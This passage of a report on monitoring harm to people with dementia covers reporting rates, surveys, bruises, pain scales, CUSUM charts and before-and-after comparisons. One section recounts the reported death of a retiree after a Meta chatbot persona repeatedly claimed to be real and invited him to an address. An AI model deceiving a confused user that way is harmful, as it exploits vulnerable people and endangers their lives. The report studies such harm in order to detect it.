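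### Searching social media

Some harms are never reported officially but do appear online. To find them, an analyst could collect posts that mention an AI product, use a language model to pick out those that describe harm, remove duplicates and group the rest by type of problem. People can post without filling in a form or meeting a deadline, and a relative who has never heard of a review procedure may still write an angry post about what happened.

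Experience with medicines suggests modest expectations for detecting harm through social media. In a European project on drug safety, Caster and colleagues (2018) tested whether statistical monitoring of Twitter and Facebook could detect side effects. It performed poorly, and they advised against pursuing it at the expense of other methods. Language models have improved greatly since then and would be far better at telling a side effect from a joke, but they cannot do much about who posts. Someone with severe dementia does not post, so posts about her have to come from relatives, if she has any, and they need to know that AI was involved.

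A search of this kind can still find a type of failure that nobody had thought of, and one clear post may be enough to reveal it. Counting posts is much less useful, since a news story or campaign can multiply them overnight.

### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

Analysts could correct for the reporting rate if they knew it. In *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), Liu and Garg estimated it without any outside record of what happened. They studied more than 100,000 reports from New York residents to the city's parks department about problems such as fallen trees. The city cannot count the trees that nobody reports, but several people often report the same tree, and Liu and Garg used these repeat reports to estimate the rate.

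The first report shows that the tree is down. From then until the city deals with it, every further report shows how quickly people in that area respond to a problem they can see. Dividing the number of these duplicates by the total waiting time gives a reporting speed, *λ*. If reports arrive at random at that speed, the chance that a problem lasting for time *T* leads to at least one report is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

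For example, if an area produces two duplicate reports for every ten days of waiting, the reporting rate *λ* is 0.2 a day, and a problem that lasts ten days has an 86% chance of being reported at least once. Liu and Garg found that reporting rates differed substantially between neighbourhoods, even for comparable incidents. A city that sent its crews wherever the most reports came from would neglect neighbourhoods that report less.

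Counting duplicate reports could work for some faults in AI. If the fall detectors in a large nursing home stop working, many employees and visitors may notice, and the number who report it gives some indication of how readily people there speak up. But when a tool sets one woman's care too low, perhaps only one person could report it, so there will be few duplicates to count.

Estimating the reporting rate from duplicate reports fails for people whose cases nobody reports, because a case enters the data only after its first report. Suppose 1,000 people suffer the same kind of harm. Half have attentive families, who send an average of two reports per case, and the other half have nobody to report for them. About 86% of the first half, or some 430 people, will appear in the data at least once. An analyst who estimates the reporting rate from these cases will get 86% and conclude that the database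 misses few harms. The true rate is 43%, and all 500 people without families are missing. The duplicates don't show that they are missing, so the analyst can discover this only by some other method.

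## Asking the person, the family and the staff

Complaints, appeals and incident reports depend on someone coming forward, but an interviewer can approach people who have said nothing. Surveys that do this have found far more harm than official channels record. However, most of the evidence comes from staff, because few people with severe dementia can answer a questionnaire.

### The person

Many people with dementia or an intellectual disability can answer questions about their care if the interviewer makes the questions easier. For example, "How have things been here lately?" requires memory, judgement and fluent speech, while "Does your hip hurt now?" requires much less, especially if the person can point to a picture or a card. If a stranger would not understand the person's speech, a trained intermediary can learn how the person communicates and help the interviewer ask the questions.

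Fewer people can take part as impairment gets worse. In their study of generative AI, Meng and colleagues used simple language, asked about one step at a time, let people set their own pace and checked that they had understood each other. Even so, they could interview only nine of the 12 people with moderate impairment and nobody with severe impairment.

These shares are a poor guide to what would happen in a care home. They are probably too high, because doctors had screened the candidates for their ability to communicate. But the interviews were also demanding, lasting 35 to 55 minutes and dealing with how people use software. The researchers relied on clinical assessments to decide who could not take part, so some of the people with severe impairment might have managed a single question about pain or hunger.

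Even simple questions can get unreliable answers. Some people agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. The interviewer can check for this by asking the same thing in opposite ways, such as "Was your lunch hot?" and later "Was your lunch cold?" Someone who always says yes will fail. Someone who answers at random has a 50% chance of passing one such pair and a 12.5% chance of passing three. A resident who fails may misreport yesterday's events, but that is no reason to ignore her when she says she is in pain.

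Research on abuse has mostly avoided these difficulties by leaving out people with dementia. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of nine studies. The residents who answered for themselves had normal cognition and knew where they were and what day it was. About 80% of Norwegian nursing home residents have dementia, according to Saga and colleagues, so a survey limited to people who meet these criteria would exclude most residents there.

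People's answers about an AI product can depend on who asks the questions. One man told Meng and colleagues that he did not dare to say everything because of his app's notice about recording. He might be just as guarded in a survey inside the app and more open with an interviewer who works for neither the developer nor the care provider.

Interviewers should also ask about things the person likes. A woman with mild impairment said she sometimes kept talking to an AI system and didn't want to stop, because it felt like company. On a satisfaction survey, this would count in the product's favour, perhaps rightly. Someone worried about dependence would want to know how many hours she spent on it and whether she still rang her friends.

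### Relatives

Relatives often disagree with the person about how well they are doing. For example, relatives tend to rate the quality of life of someone with dementia lower than that person does. The two usually agree more about things an observer can see, such as walking, than about pain or mood.

A high rate of agreement can conceal a serious problem. Suppose 100 residents and their relatives separately say whether the resident is in pain:

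| | Relative says pain | Relative says no pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident says pain | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Resident says no pain | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree in 70 cases. But if their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree in 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 57.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

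(0.70 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.29,

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the residents are right about their own pain, the relatives have missed 20 of the 35 who are suffering, a sensitivity of only 43%.

Staff may also misjudge how residents are doing. Cooper, Marston and colleagues (2018), in *Do care homes deliver person-centred care?*, surveyed 1,544 staff in 92 English care home units. They also asked the carer who worked most closely with each resident with dementia to rate that resident's quality of life. Staff were slightly more likely to report abuse or neglect in units where these ratings were higher. This may be a coincidence, but the researchers also suggest that burnt-out staff may treat residents worse and notice less of their distress. A deployer that relied on such ratings to monitor an AI system could easily be misled.

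Carers may also judge an AI system by different standards from the person who uses it. In the study by Meng and colleagues, carers and doctors cared more about preventing mistakes, so they praised restrictions that people with mild impairment resented. Half of the 14 people who spoke for someone else were doctors, and clinicians had recommended some of the products. Carers and doctors may be good judges of safety, but a deployer should not treat their approval as the user's own.

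#### What relatives report about abuse

Few studies have asked relatives about abuse on a large scale. *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings* (Agaliotis, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found only one survey of relatives, which reached them by dialling random telephone numbers in Michigan. This avoided recruiting through the homes, which might steer researchers towards satisfied families. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which a quarter of relatives reported physical abuse. Agaliotis and colleagues conclude that relatives and staff typically report the most abuse, but there is very little evidence for this conclusion about relatives.

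Relatives are better at finding lasting conditions than brief events. Those interviewed by Saga and colleagues found overgrown toenails that had cut into a resident's toes, a pad that was wet every time a daughter came to change it, and dentures that fitted too badly to eat with. One relative asked for an X-ray after a fall, but the home refused. An X-ray taken a week after the fall showed two fractures in the pelvis.

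A relative who visits for two hours twice a week is present for 4 of the week's 168 hours, or 2.4%. If a carer shouts at the resident once a week, at a random time, the relative has a 71% chance of being there for at least one incident in a year. If it happens once a month, the chance is 25%. Both figures are too high, because a carer is less likely to shout in front of a visitor. Most relatives are also absent at night and leave the room during washing and toileting. A bruise that lasts a week will still be there on the next visit, although it may not show who caused it.

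Relatives know even less about software, because they usually cannot see the care notes or tell whether a person or a program wrote them.

Some residents have no relatives who could answer. American estimates suggest that a few per cent of nursing home residents can neither make their own decisions nor rely on a relative or friend to make them. The share without a regular visitor must be larger, since some relatives sign forms from another city and see very little of the resident. A home could count these residents from its visitor records and send an independent visitor to them first. Otherwise, a family survey with a 90% response rate could still miss every resident who has no family.

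### Staff and family carers

In the analysis by Yon and colleagues, 64.2% of staff admitted to at least one act of abuse in the past year. This figure comes from four studies with 1,405 staff. There were too few studies to calculate an overall figure for residents, but the researchers could compare particular types of abuse:

| Type | Reported by residents | Admitted by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological abuse | 33.4% | 32.5% |
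| Physical abuse | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| Neglect | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Sexual abuse | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Residents reported more physical abuse than staff did, so they do not always report less. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. For example, the 95% confidence interval for psychological abuse reported by residents runs from 6.3% to 78.9%.

A Czech study allows a more direct comparison because it questioned both residents and staff. According to *Staff-to-resident abuse in nursing homes* (Hirt, Adlbrecht and colleagues, 2022), 5% to 11% of the residents and more than half of the staff reported abuse. The researchers interviewed the residents but gave the staff anonymous questionnaires, so some of the gap may come from residents' reluctance to criticise the people they depend on.

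The two percentages also measure different things. Imagine a home with 40 residents and 20 staff. If 12 of the staff each shout once at the same resident, 60% of staff have committed abuse but 2.5% of residents have suffered it. If one night worker neglects every resident, the figures are 5% of staff and 100% of residents. A survey of staff can show that a home has a problem, but not how many residents it affects.

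#### The Norwegian survey

*Elder abuse in Norwegian nursing homes* (Botngård, Eide and colleagues, 2020) analysed questionnaires from 3,693 nursing staff in 100 homes. Staff reported how often in the past year they had committed each of 35 listed acts or seen a colleague do so. The questionnaires did not collect names or birth dates, and staff put their completed copies in a sealed box.

Of the staff who answered all the relevant questions, 60.3% admitted at least one act of abuse or neglect, and 76% had seen one. Neglect was the most common admission. About 31% had neglected a resident's oral care, 25% had ignored a resident, and 12% had stopped a resident from using the alarm. About 27% had yelled at a resident. Staff in other Norwegian studies said they would not put these kinds of harm in an incident report.

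Staff may report seeing more abuse and neglect than they admit to committing because criticising a colleague is easier, or because several people see the same incident. The gap was larger for physical abuse, which 23% had seen and 10% admitted, than for neglect, which 58% had seen and 47% admitted. Botngård and colleagues suggest that staff find neglect easier to admit because they blame it on the system.

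#### The English survey

In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, 51% of staff said they had committed or seen potentially abusive or neglectful behaviour at least sometimes in the previous three months. At least one person reported such behaviour in 91 of the 92 units. The most common reports were that a resident had to wait for care (26%), that someone avoided a resident with challenging behaviour (25%) and that a resident did not get enough time to eat (19%).

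Official figures are much lower than staff reports. Cooper and colleagues note that English authorities concluded 39,485 safeguarding cases about care home residents in 2015–16, when the country had nearly 15,000 care homes. That is about 2.6 cases per home in a year, of which roughly 0.9 concerned neglect. Some gap is expected, because a single late visit to the toilet would not normally justify an investigation. But neglect severe enough to investigate is unlikely to be this rare when staff in almost every unit report milder forms.

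Physical abuse made up 27% of the official cases, but only about 1% of staff in the survey said that someone had hit or shaken a resident. Official channels probably pick up violence better than neglect. The survey may also have missed some violence, because the researchers had told staff they would report any concerning abuse to the manager.

#### Family carers at home

Many people with dementia live with a relative, and no colleague is there to see what happens. In a survey published in the BMJ in 2009, Claudia Cooper, Gill Livingston and others asked 220 family carers in Britain how often in the past three months they had acted in five psychologically and five physically abusive ways (Medical Xpress, *'Abusive behavior' towards people with dementia by family carers is common*, 2009). About 52% reported some abusive behaviour, which could be as little as very occasional yelling, and 34%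 reported a level that the researchers classed as significant.

Only three people (1.4%) reported significant physical abuse. According to Community Care, 3% were sometimes afraid they might hit or hurt the person, and the survey probably missed the most serious abuse. Someone who regularly beats a parent has good reason to refuse to take part or to lie. Even so, a third of carers told researchers about conduct they would be very unlikely to report to the authorities.

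### Why people answer when they would not report

Staff who file an incident report single themselves out. A survey asks everyone the same questions, so nobody stands out by answering.

The better questionnaires also avoid the word "abuse", because even experienced staff disagree about what counts as abuse. Cooper and colleagues asked staff whether they had made a resident wait or had moved someone without enough care, then classified the answers themselves. Johansson, Sandberg and colleagues (2024), in *Health and social care staff's recognition of elder abuse*, gave Swedish dementia care staff a questionnaire about ways a family might manage difficult behaviour. None of the 38 staff correctly identified all five abusive strategies.

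If a nurse writes in an anonymous survey that somebody on her ward hit a resident, researchers may not know which resident needs help. As a compromise, Cooper and colleagues recorded the care home but not the individual, and alerted the manager to the most serious answers. They acknowledge that this may have discouraged some people from answering honestly.

Anonymous answers also lack context. *Abusive episodes among home-dwelling persons with dementia and their informal caregivers*, a Norwegian study, warns that a questionnaire does not reveal how severe an episode was or what led to it. A carer who shouts to stop someone touching a hot stove may tick the same box as one who shouts every evening.

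### How definitions and response rates change the figures

The same answers can produce very different headlines, depending on how often something has to happen before researchers count it:

| Survey and behaviour | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Botngård and colleagues: neglect by staff | 46.9% (once in a year) | 27.6% (at least twice) |
| Botngård and colleagues: psychological abuse by staff | 40.5% (once in a year) | 21.5% (at least twice) |
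| Cooper and colleagues: making a resident wait | 52.3% (including "almost never") | 26.0% (at least "sometimes") |
| Medical Xpress: abuse by family carers | 52.3% (any) | 33.6% ("significant") |

Countries are therefore hard to compare. Agaliotis and colleagues found 81 different descriptors of abuse and various recall periods in the studies they reviewed. The share of staff who had witnessed abuse ranged from 44% over four weeks to 1.4% over 12 months, although the longer period should have given the higher share if the studies had measured the same thing. Some percentages also leave people out. Hirt and colleagues list figures from 4% to 99% for psychological abuse reported by residents or others, and note that one of the studies behind that range counted only people who had answered the questions.

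Non-response adds more uncertainty. In the Norwegian survey, 6,337 staff were eligible, but only 3,124 gave enough answers for the overall figure, and 1,881 of these admitted an act. The true share would be about 30% if none of the staff left out of that figure had committed an act, and about 80% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much depends on people who did not answer. Of the first 100 homes that Botngård and colleagues invited, 27 declined, and homes with more problems may have been more likely to decline.

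More admissions do not always mean worse care. Among Norwegian staff, 51% of those with up to four years of university education admitted neglect, compared with 32% of those with only primary schooling. The researchers suspect that trained staff recognise more of their own failings. If so, a home that trains its staff well could see its survey results get worse while its care improves. A deployer that trains carers to spot AI errors should expect the same effect.

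### A death that a family traced to a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and told his wife, Linda, that he was going to visit a friend in New York. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

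The family tried hard to stop him. Linda thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She asked him whom he was visiting, put their daughter Julie on the phone and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not keep him at home but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left that evening, fell near a car park and stopped breathing. Doctors restored his pulse, but he was brain dead, and they pronounced him dead on 28 March.

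The family discovered the conversations the day after his fall, while he was still on life support. They checked his calls and text messages first and found nothing, then found messages in Facebook Messenger from "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Linda did not know who this was, but Julie recognised that it was an AI.

The chatbot had told him repeatedly that it was real, invited him to an apartment and given him an address. The whole exchange was about a thousand words, so anyone who opened it could have read it in a few minutes. He had also written in it that he'd had a stroke and was confused. The chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. "AI" remained in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick like the ones Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

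Asking the man who his friend was could not have revealed the danger, because he believed she was real. His family noticed the change in his behaviour and recognised it as dangerous, but they thought a swindler had lured him out. They discovered their mistake only because they could open his phone, the app had kept the messages, and one of them knew what a chatbot persona was. The death certificate gives the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

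The public learned about the case more than four months after the death. According to The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather's death* (2026), Horwitz first heard of it from an email that read "Meta AI killed my relative". OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is dated 14 August, around the time of the press report. Horwitz found that the persona was still suggesting meetings to users four months after the death. Meta declined to comment on the death.

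This case shows that a database built from press reports will miss cases in which no relative finds the messages or contacts a journalist, though one case cannot show how often cases like it occur.

### What to ask about an AI system

If an interviewer had asked Linda on the morning of 25 March whether her husband used an AI companion, she would presumably have said no. But she could have said whether he had mentioned a new friend or made plans she couldn't explain. Researchers learned to ask about specific acts instead of "abuse", and the same approach should work for AI. Interviewers should ask relatives and carers about things they can observe, and an investigator should then find out whether software was involved.

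| Use of AI | Relatives or carers can often answer | They cannot answer from observation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hours of care | Which help stopped after the assessment? What does she now go without? | Did people with the same needs get more? |
| Writing care notes | Does this note match what you saw that day? | Does the software play down some groups' needs? |
| Detecting falls | Was she on the floor when you came in? Had an alarm sounded? | How many falls did both the staff and the detector miss? |
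| Conversation | Has he mentioned a new friend, a secret or an unusual plan? | How does the chatbot respond to other users? Did an update change it? |

The people who use conversational products most freely have the fewest informants. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the people who used AI for companionship mostly had mild impairment or lived alone. Many of them can describe their conversations, so an interviewer should start with them. People with more severe impairment tended to use AI for a specific task with a carer beside them, who can describe what appeared on the screen. The most worrying case is someone like Wongbandue, who was too confused to judge the messages but could still use a phone alone.

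Staff can answer questions that relatives cannot. For example, an employer could ask them how often they approve an AI-written note without reading it, or use a tool the organisation has not authorised. Staff are unlikely to admit either if they have to give their names, and in a team of six, even an unsigned form may not feel anonymous.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, gives them more protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but if a share *π* of staff approve notes unread, the expected share of yes answers is

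0.5 + 0.5*π*.

If 60% answer yes, the estimate of *π* is 20%. This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 staff, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 8 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The technique therefore suits a large care provider or a group of councils better than a single home, and it works only if staff understand the instructions and trust them.

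## Physical signs, behaviour and outcome statistics

Someone who cannot answer a question may still lose weight, flinch when a carer lifts her arm, or arrive at hospital with an infected sore. These are proxy indicators, measurable signs that tend to accompany harm and can be used when nobody has reported it. They do not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to speak up, but nearly all of them also appear in people who have not been harmed.

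### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator changes as the harm does, has few other causes, and is measured by someone with no stake in the result. Weight meets the first condition, because a resident who gets too little help with eating will lose weight. It meets the other two less well, since cancer and advanced dementia also cause weight loss, and the staff who weigh her may be the ones who failed to help her eat.

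The likelihood ratio combines the first two conditions. It is the share of harmed people who show the sign divided by the share of unharmed people who show it, or sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of harm by this ratio gives the odds after an observer sees the sign. If one resident in 20 has suffered abuse, the odds are 1 to 19. A sign that is eight times as common among abused residents as among others raises the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. The calculation assumes that observers record signs honestly and carefully.

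### Bruises

*Bruising as a Forensic Marker of Physical Elder Abuse* (Wiglesworth, Austin and colleagues, 2009) found a ratio of roughly eight for large bruises. The study recruited people aged 65 and over from the cases of a Californian agency that investigates elder abuse, and a nurse examined all of their skin. A panel of geriatricians, who were not told about the bruises, then reviewed the other evidence and confirmed physical abuse only if they all agreed. They confirmed it for 67 participants, 48 of whom had bruises. The comparison group was 68 older people from an earlier study who had accidental bruises.

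| Sign | Abused, with bruises | Accidental bruises only |
|---|---|---|
| A bruise of 5 cm or more | 56% | 7% |
| A bruise on the head, neck or torso | 40% | 13% |
| A bruise on the outer right arm | 25% | 7% |

The table leaves out the 19 victims who had no bruises. If we include them, about 40% of victims had a large bruise, so a check for large bruises would have missed the other 60%.

Among participants who answered for themselves, 91% of the abused group and 29% of the comparison group knew what had caused at least one of their bruises. Eight of the abused participants had test scores that suggested cognitive impairment, and all eight named a cause. Asking someone with mild or moderate dementia about a bruise is therefore worthwhile.

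These figures may make bruises look like a better indicator of abuse than they are. A large bruise on the face tends to prompt someone to call the agency, so abuse that nobody reports may leave smaller marks. The abused participants were also fairly independent. Four in five needed no help with basic daily activities, and only three lacked the capacity to consent to the study. Someone who needs lifting several times a day may get marks on her arms even from careful handling.

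The earlier study, *Bruising in the Geriatric Population* (Mosqueda, Burnight and Liao, 2006), found nearly 90% of accidental bruises on the arms and legs, and none on the neck, ears, genitals, buttocks or soles of the feet. It followed 101 people, so up to about 3% of people could still get an accidental bruise in one of those places over a similar period. Half of the bruises had gone by the sixth day, so a monthly skin check would miss most of them. The colour of a bruise did not show how old it was.

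Carers often explain an injury as a fall. Rosen and colleagues tested how well injuries distinguish abuse from falls. From 100 successfully prosecuted abuse cases, they compared the 78 victims who had visible injuries with 78 similar people who had fallen. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, 67% of the injured victims had injuries to the face, mouth or neck, against 28% of those who fell. Leg injuries were less common among the victims, at 9% against 41%. But in the other 22% of the prosecuted cases the victim had no visible injury, even though prosecutors probably prefer cases with clear physical evidence. Yonashiro-Cho, Gassoumis and colleagues (2019), in *IT'S ACTUALLY WORSE THAN IT LOOKS*, found the same share when forensic nurses examined 61 physically abused people. Even a perfect examination for visible injuries would therefore miss about a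 fifth of victims like these.

No physical sign is known to prove elder abuse by itself, according to *Types, characteristics and anatomic location of physical signs in elder abuse* (van Houten, Vloet and colleagues, 2021). Common injuries are especially weak evidence. *Predictors of Physical Abuse in Elder Patients With Fracture* reports that American emergency departments recorded physical abuse in 406 of about 3.8 million older patients with fractures, or about one in 9,300. The true share must be higher because doctors miss cases. If the recorded share were correct, a sign with a likelihood ratio of eight would raise the probability of abuse to only about one in 1,200.

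### A pain scale for people who cannot speak

Harm that leaves no mark may still change how a person behaves. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) is a short observation for people who cannot describe their pain. Warden, Hurley and Volicer, in *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD)*, studied 19 residents of dementia units at an American veterans' hospital. An observer gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items. The descriptions below follow Interior Health's *Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) Scale*, a form from a Canadian health authority:

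| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Laboured at times, or briefly too fast | Noisy and laboured, too fast for long periods, or waxing and waning with pauses |
| Voice | No sounds of distress | Occasional moans, or quiet complaints | Repeated calling out, loud moans or crying |
| Face | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
| Body | Relaxed | Tense, fidgeting or pacing | Rigid, fists clenched, knees drawn up, pushing away or hitting |
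| Response to comfort | Needs none | A voice or touch helps | Nothing helps |

The total runs from 0 to 10, and a common cut-off treats 2 or more as pain. A woman who frowns and fidgets reaches the cut-off but may only be frightened or need the toilet. A man with Parkinson's disease may score too low because his face hardly moves. Anyone on sedatives may also score too low, so a drug prescribed for agitation can hide the pain that caused the agitation.

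The scale's sensitivity and specificity are hard to calculate because the people it is meant for cannot confirm whether they are in pain. Researchers mostly check whether observers agree and whether the scores match those of other scales. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* covers 12 PAINAD studies, in which agreement between observers ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Correlations used to test whether the scale measures pain ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. The review rated the evidence on responsiveness (whether the score changes when the pain does) as inadequate. This is a serious gap for monitoring, which relies on detecting change.

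In a study cited by *Chronic pain in Alzheimer disease and the role of neuroimmune interactions*, 42% of people reported pain themselves, while PAINAD indicated it in 52%. These totals do not show whether the two methods found pain in the same people.

A home that scores residents' pain only while they sit quietly will probably miss some of it. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, assessed 63 London hospital patients with dementia. At rest, 40% reached the PAINAD cut-off, compared with 51% of the 35 who had a PAINAD score after movement, such as getting from bed to chair. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* notes that studies also differ in who does the scoring. A regular carer knows what is normal for the resident, but may be the person whose handling causes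 the pain.

### Statistics across many people

Some harm shows up only when someone counts events across a home, a region or all the users of a product. Five measures are common:

| Measure | How harm can raise it | Other causes | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | Missed meals, too little help with eating | Cancer, advanced dementia | Care staff |
| Pressure sores | Staff do not turn the person or change wet pads | Poor circulation, the last days of life | Care staff, hospitals |
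| Sedative use | Staff use drugs to control behaviour | Psychosis, severe distress | Prescribers, pharmacies |
| Hospital admissions | Untreated infections, injuries | Ordinary illness, local habits | Hospitals |
| Deaths | Any severe harm | Old age and illness | Doctors, registrars |

The last column matters because the people who record a sign may have a reason to underreport it. Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, cite earlier research in which US nursing homes reported only 60% of the pressure sores that appeared in insurance claims for long-stay residents. Hospital staff examine a resident afresh and have less reason to protect the home. One of the studies reviewed by Agaliotis and colleagues used hospital records to look for clinical signs of neglect in 430 people from 105 long-term care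 facilities. Hospitals still have some stake in what they record, because they are not to blame for a sore that was present on admission.

A low figure can also be a bad sign. Hospital admissions fall when a care home prevents infections, but also when it stops sending sick residents to hospital. Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, but data on them come too late to help the residents who died, and most deaths are unrelated to poor care.

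### Cumulative-sum charts

One bad month may be bad luck, so a monitoring system has to add up small excesses over time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with the formula

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is the number of events in month *t*, and *k* is a reference value between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. The sum *S* starts at 0, rises in months with more than *k* events and falls in months with fewer. When it reaches a chosen threshold, someone investigates. The sum never drops below zero, so a long run of good months cannot mask a later deterioration.

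Suppose a home normally has two new pressure sores a month and wants to know if the rate doubles to four. It sets *k* at 3 and the threshold at 5:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sores | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm comes in month 8. No single month is unusual, since a home that averages two sores a month will have five or more in about one month in 19.

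If sores occur independently and the rate stays at two, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 16 years. That is fine for one home, but a regulator who watches 1,000 such homes will get about five false alarms a month.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as normal. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, calculated baseline rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and used them to monitor newborns' health in 2005. A baseline like this helps detect changes. But if a home has always had too many sores, its own history makes them look normal, so its rate should also be compared with rates at similar homes.

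A fair chart has to allow for differences in patients' risk of dying. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version that gives each patient a score based on *p*, the expected probability of death. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a death adds log(2/(1 + *p*)) to the sum, and a survival adds log(1/(1 + *p*)), which is negative. A death therefore adds 0.68 if the patient's risk was 1%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%.

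Charts of this type have been used routinely in England since 2007, when Imperial College London began producing monthly alerts about high death rates in hospitals. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

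### How early a chart could have detected Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998. He signed many of their death certificates himself, so the stated causes were unreliable, but he could not hide the number of deaths.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a CUSUM chart could in theory have detected Harold Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He had killed about 64 patients by then and went on to kill at least 150 more. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) puts the alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison used. In practice, nobody could have run the chart in 1985, because the necessary figures on deaths per doctor did not exist.

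False alarms would also have been a problem. Researchers at Imperial College applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that 33 of them, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that a chart set to detect a larger excess of deaths flagged Shipman and 11 others. At that rate, monitoring the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced over 300 suspects.

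Poor data and large numbers of patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the other alarms, but an investigator who accepts this explanation too readily will overlook anyone who harms nursing home residents. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using the charts for screening and then investigating cautiously in several stages.

Shipman's killings were also unusually easy to detect from death statistics. Thomas reports that about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, and nearly 40 more in 1998. An algorithm that slightly shortened the lives of many people, each with a different doctor, would produce no such peak in any one doctor's figures.

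### How nursing homes hid their use of antipsychotics

An indicator can become unreliable once people are judged by it. American nursing homes have long given antipsychotic drugs to residents with dementia to control their behaviour. In 2012 the federal government began publishing each home's rate of use, and in 2015 it added the rate to the homes' star ratings. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. The homes themselves report both the drug use and the diagnoses.

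This gives a home two ways to improve its rating without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose 20 of its 100 residents take antipsychotics and none has an excluded diagnosis, so its rate is 20%. If staff record schizophrenia for eight of the 20, those eight are excluded and the rate falls to 13% (12 of 92). The home can also leave some of the drug use out of its reports.

Chen and Grabowski looked for both practices by comparing the homes' reports with insurance claims for about 239,000 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported also appeared in claims from the previous year. The homes reported 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in prescription claims. Where both sources showed drug use, 37% of cases had an excluded diagnosis in the home's report, and almost half of these diagnoses appeared only there.

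A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 40 years may go a year without a doctor billing for it, and claims from private Medicare plans are sometimes incomplete. But schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so a new diagnosis in an 83-year-old with dementia is suspicious. According to official figures, potentially inappropriate use fell by a third in the five years after 2012, which may reflect a mix of real improvement and relabelling.

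Regulators could make this harder by publishing the rate with and without exclusions and by measuring drug use from pharmacy claims. The same precaution applies to AI, because if a contract penalises a supplier for missed falls but not for falls labelled "device offline", the supplier has a reason to overuse that label.

### Comparing sites before and after an AI system arrives

A deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system on or for people) can check whether outcomes got worse after it introduced the system. Outcomes also change for other reasons, such as a bad winter, so the deployer should compare the change with that at similar sites without the system.

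Suppose a group of care homes introduces software that summarises care notes. The homes with the software have 1,000 residents, and so do the comparison homes:

| Hospital admissions | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with the software | 400 | 460 | +60 |
| Homes without it | 380 | 410 | +30 |

The software's apparent effect is 60 − 30 = 30 extra admissions per 1,000 residents. But admissions vary by chance. If they occur independently, the 95% margin of error is about

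1.96 × √(400 + 460 + 380 + 410) ≈ 80,

so the true effect could be anything from 50 fewer admissions to 110 more. With ten times as many residents and the same rates, the estimate would be 30 per 1,000, give or take 25. A single home therefore has little chance of detecting moderate harm in this way, while a supplier with hundreds of customers might.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. That assumption fails if managers buy the software because their homes are already short of staff and getting worse. Introducing it at different sites in random order would largely solve this problem. If a government switches every site to a new tool on the same day, no sites are left for comparison.

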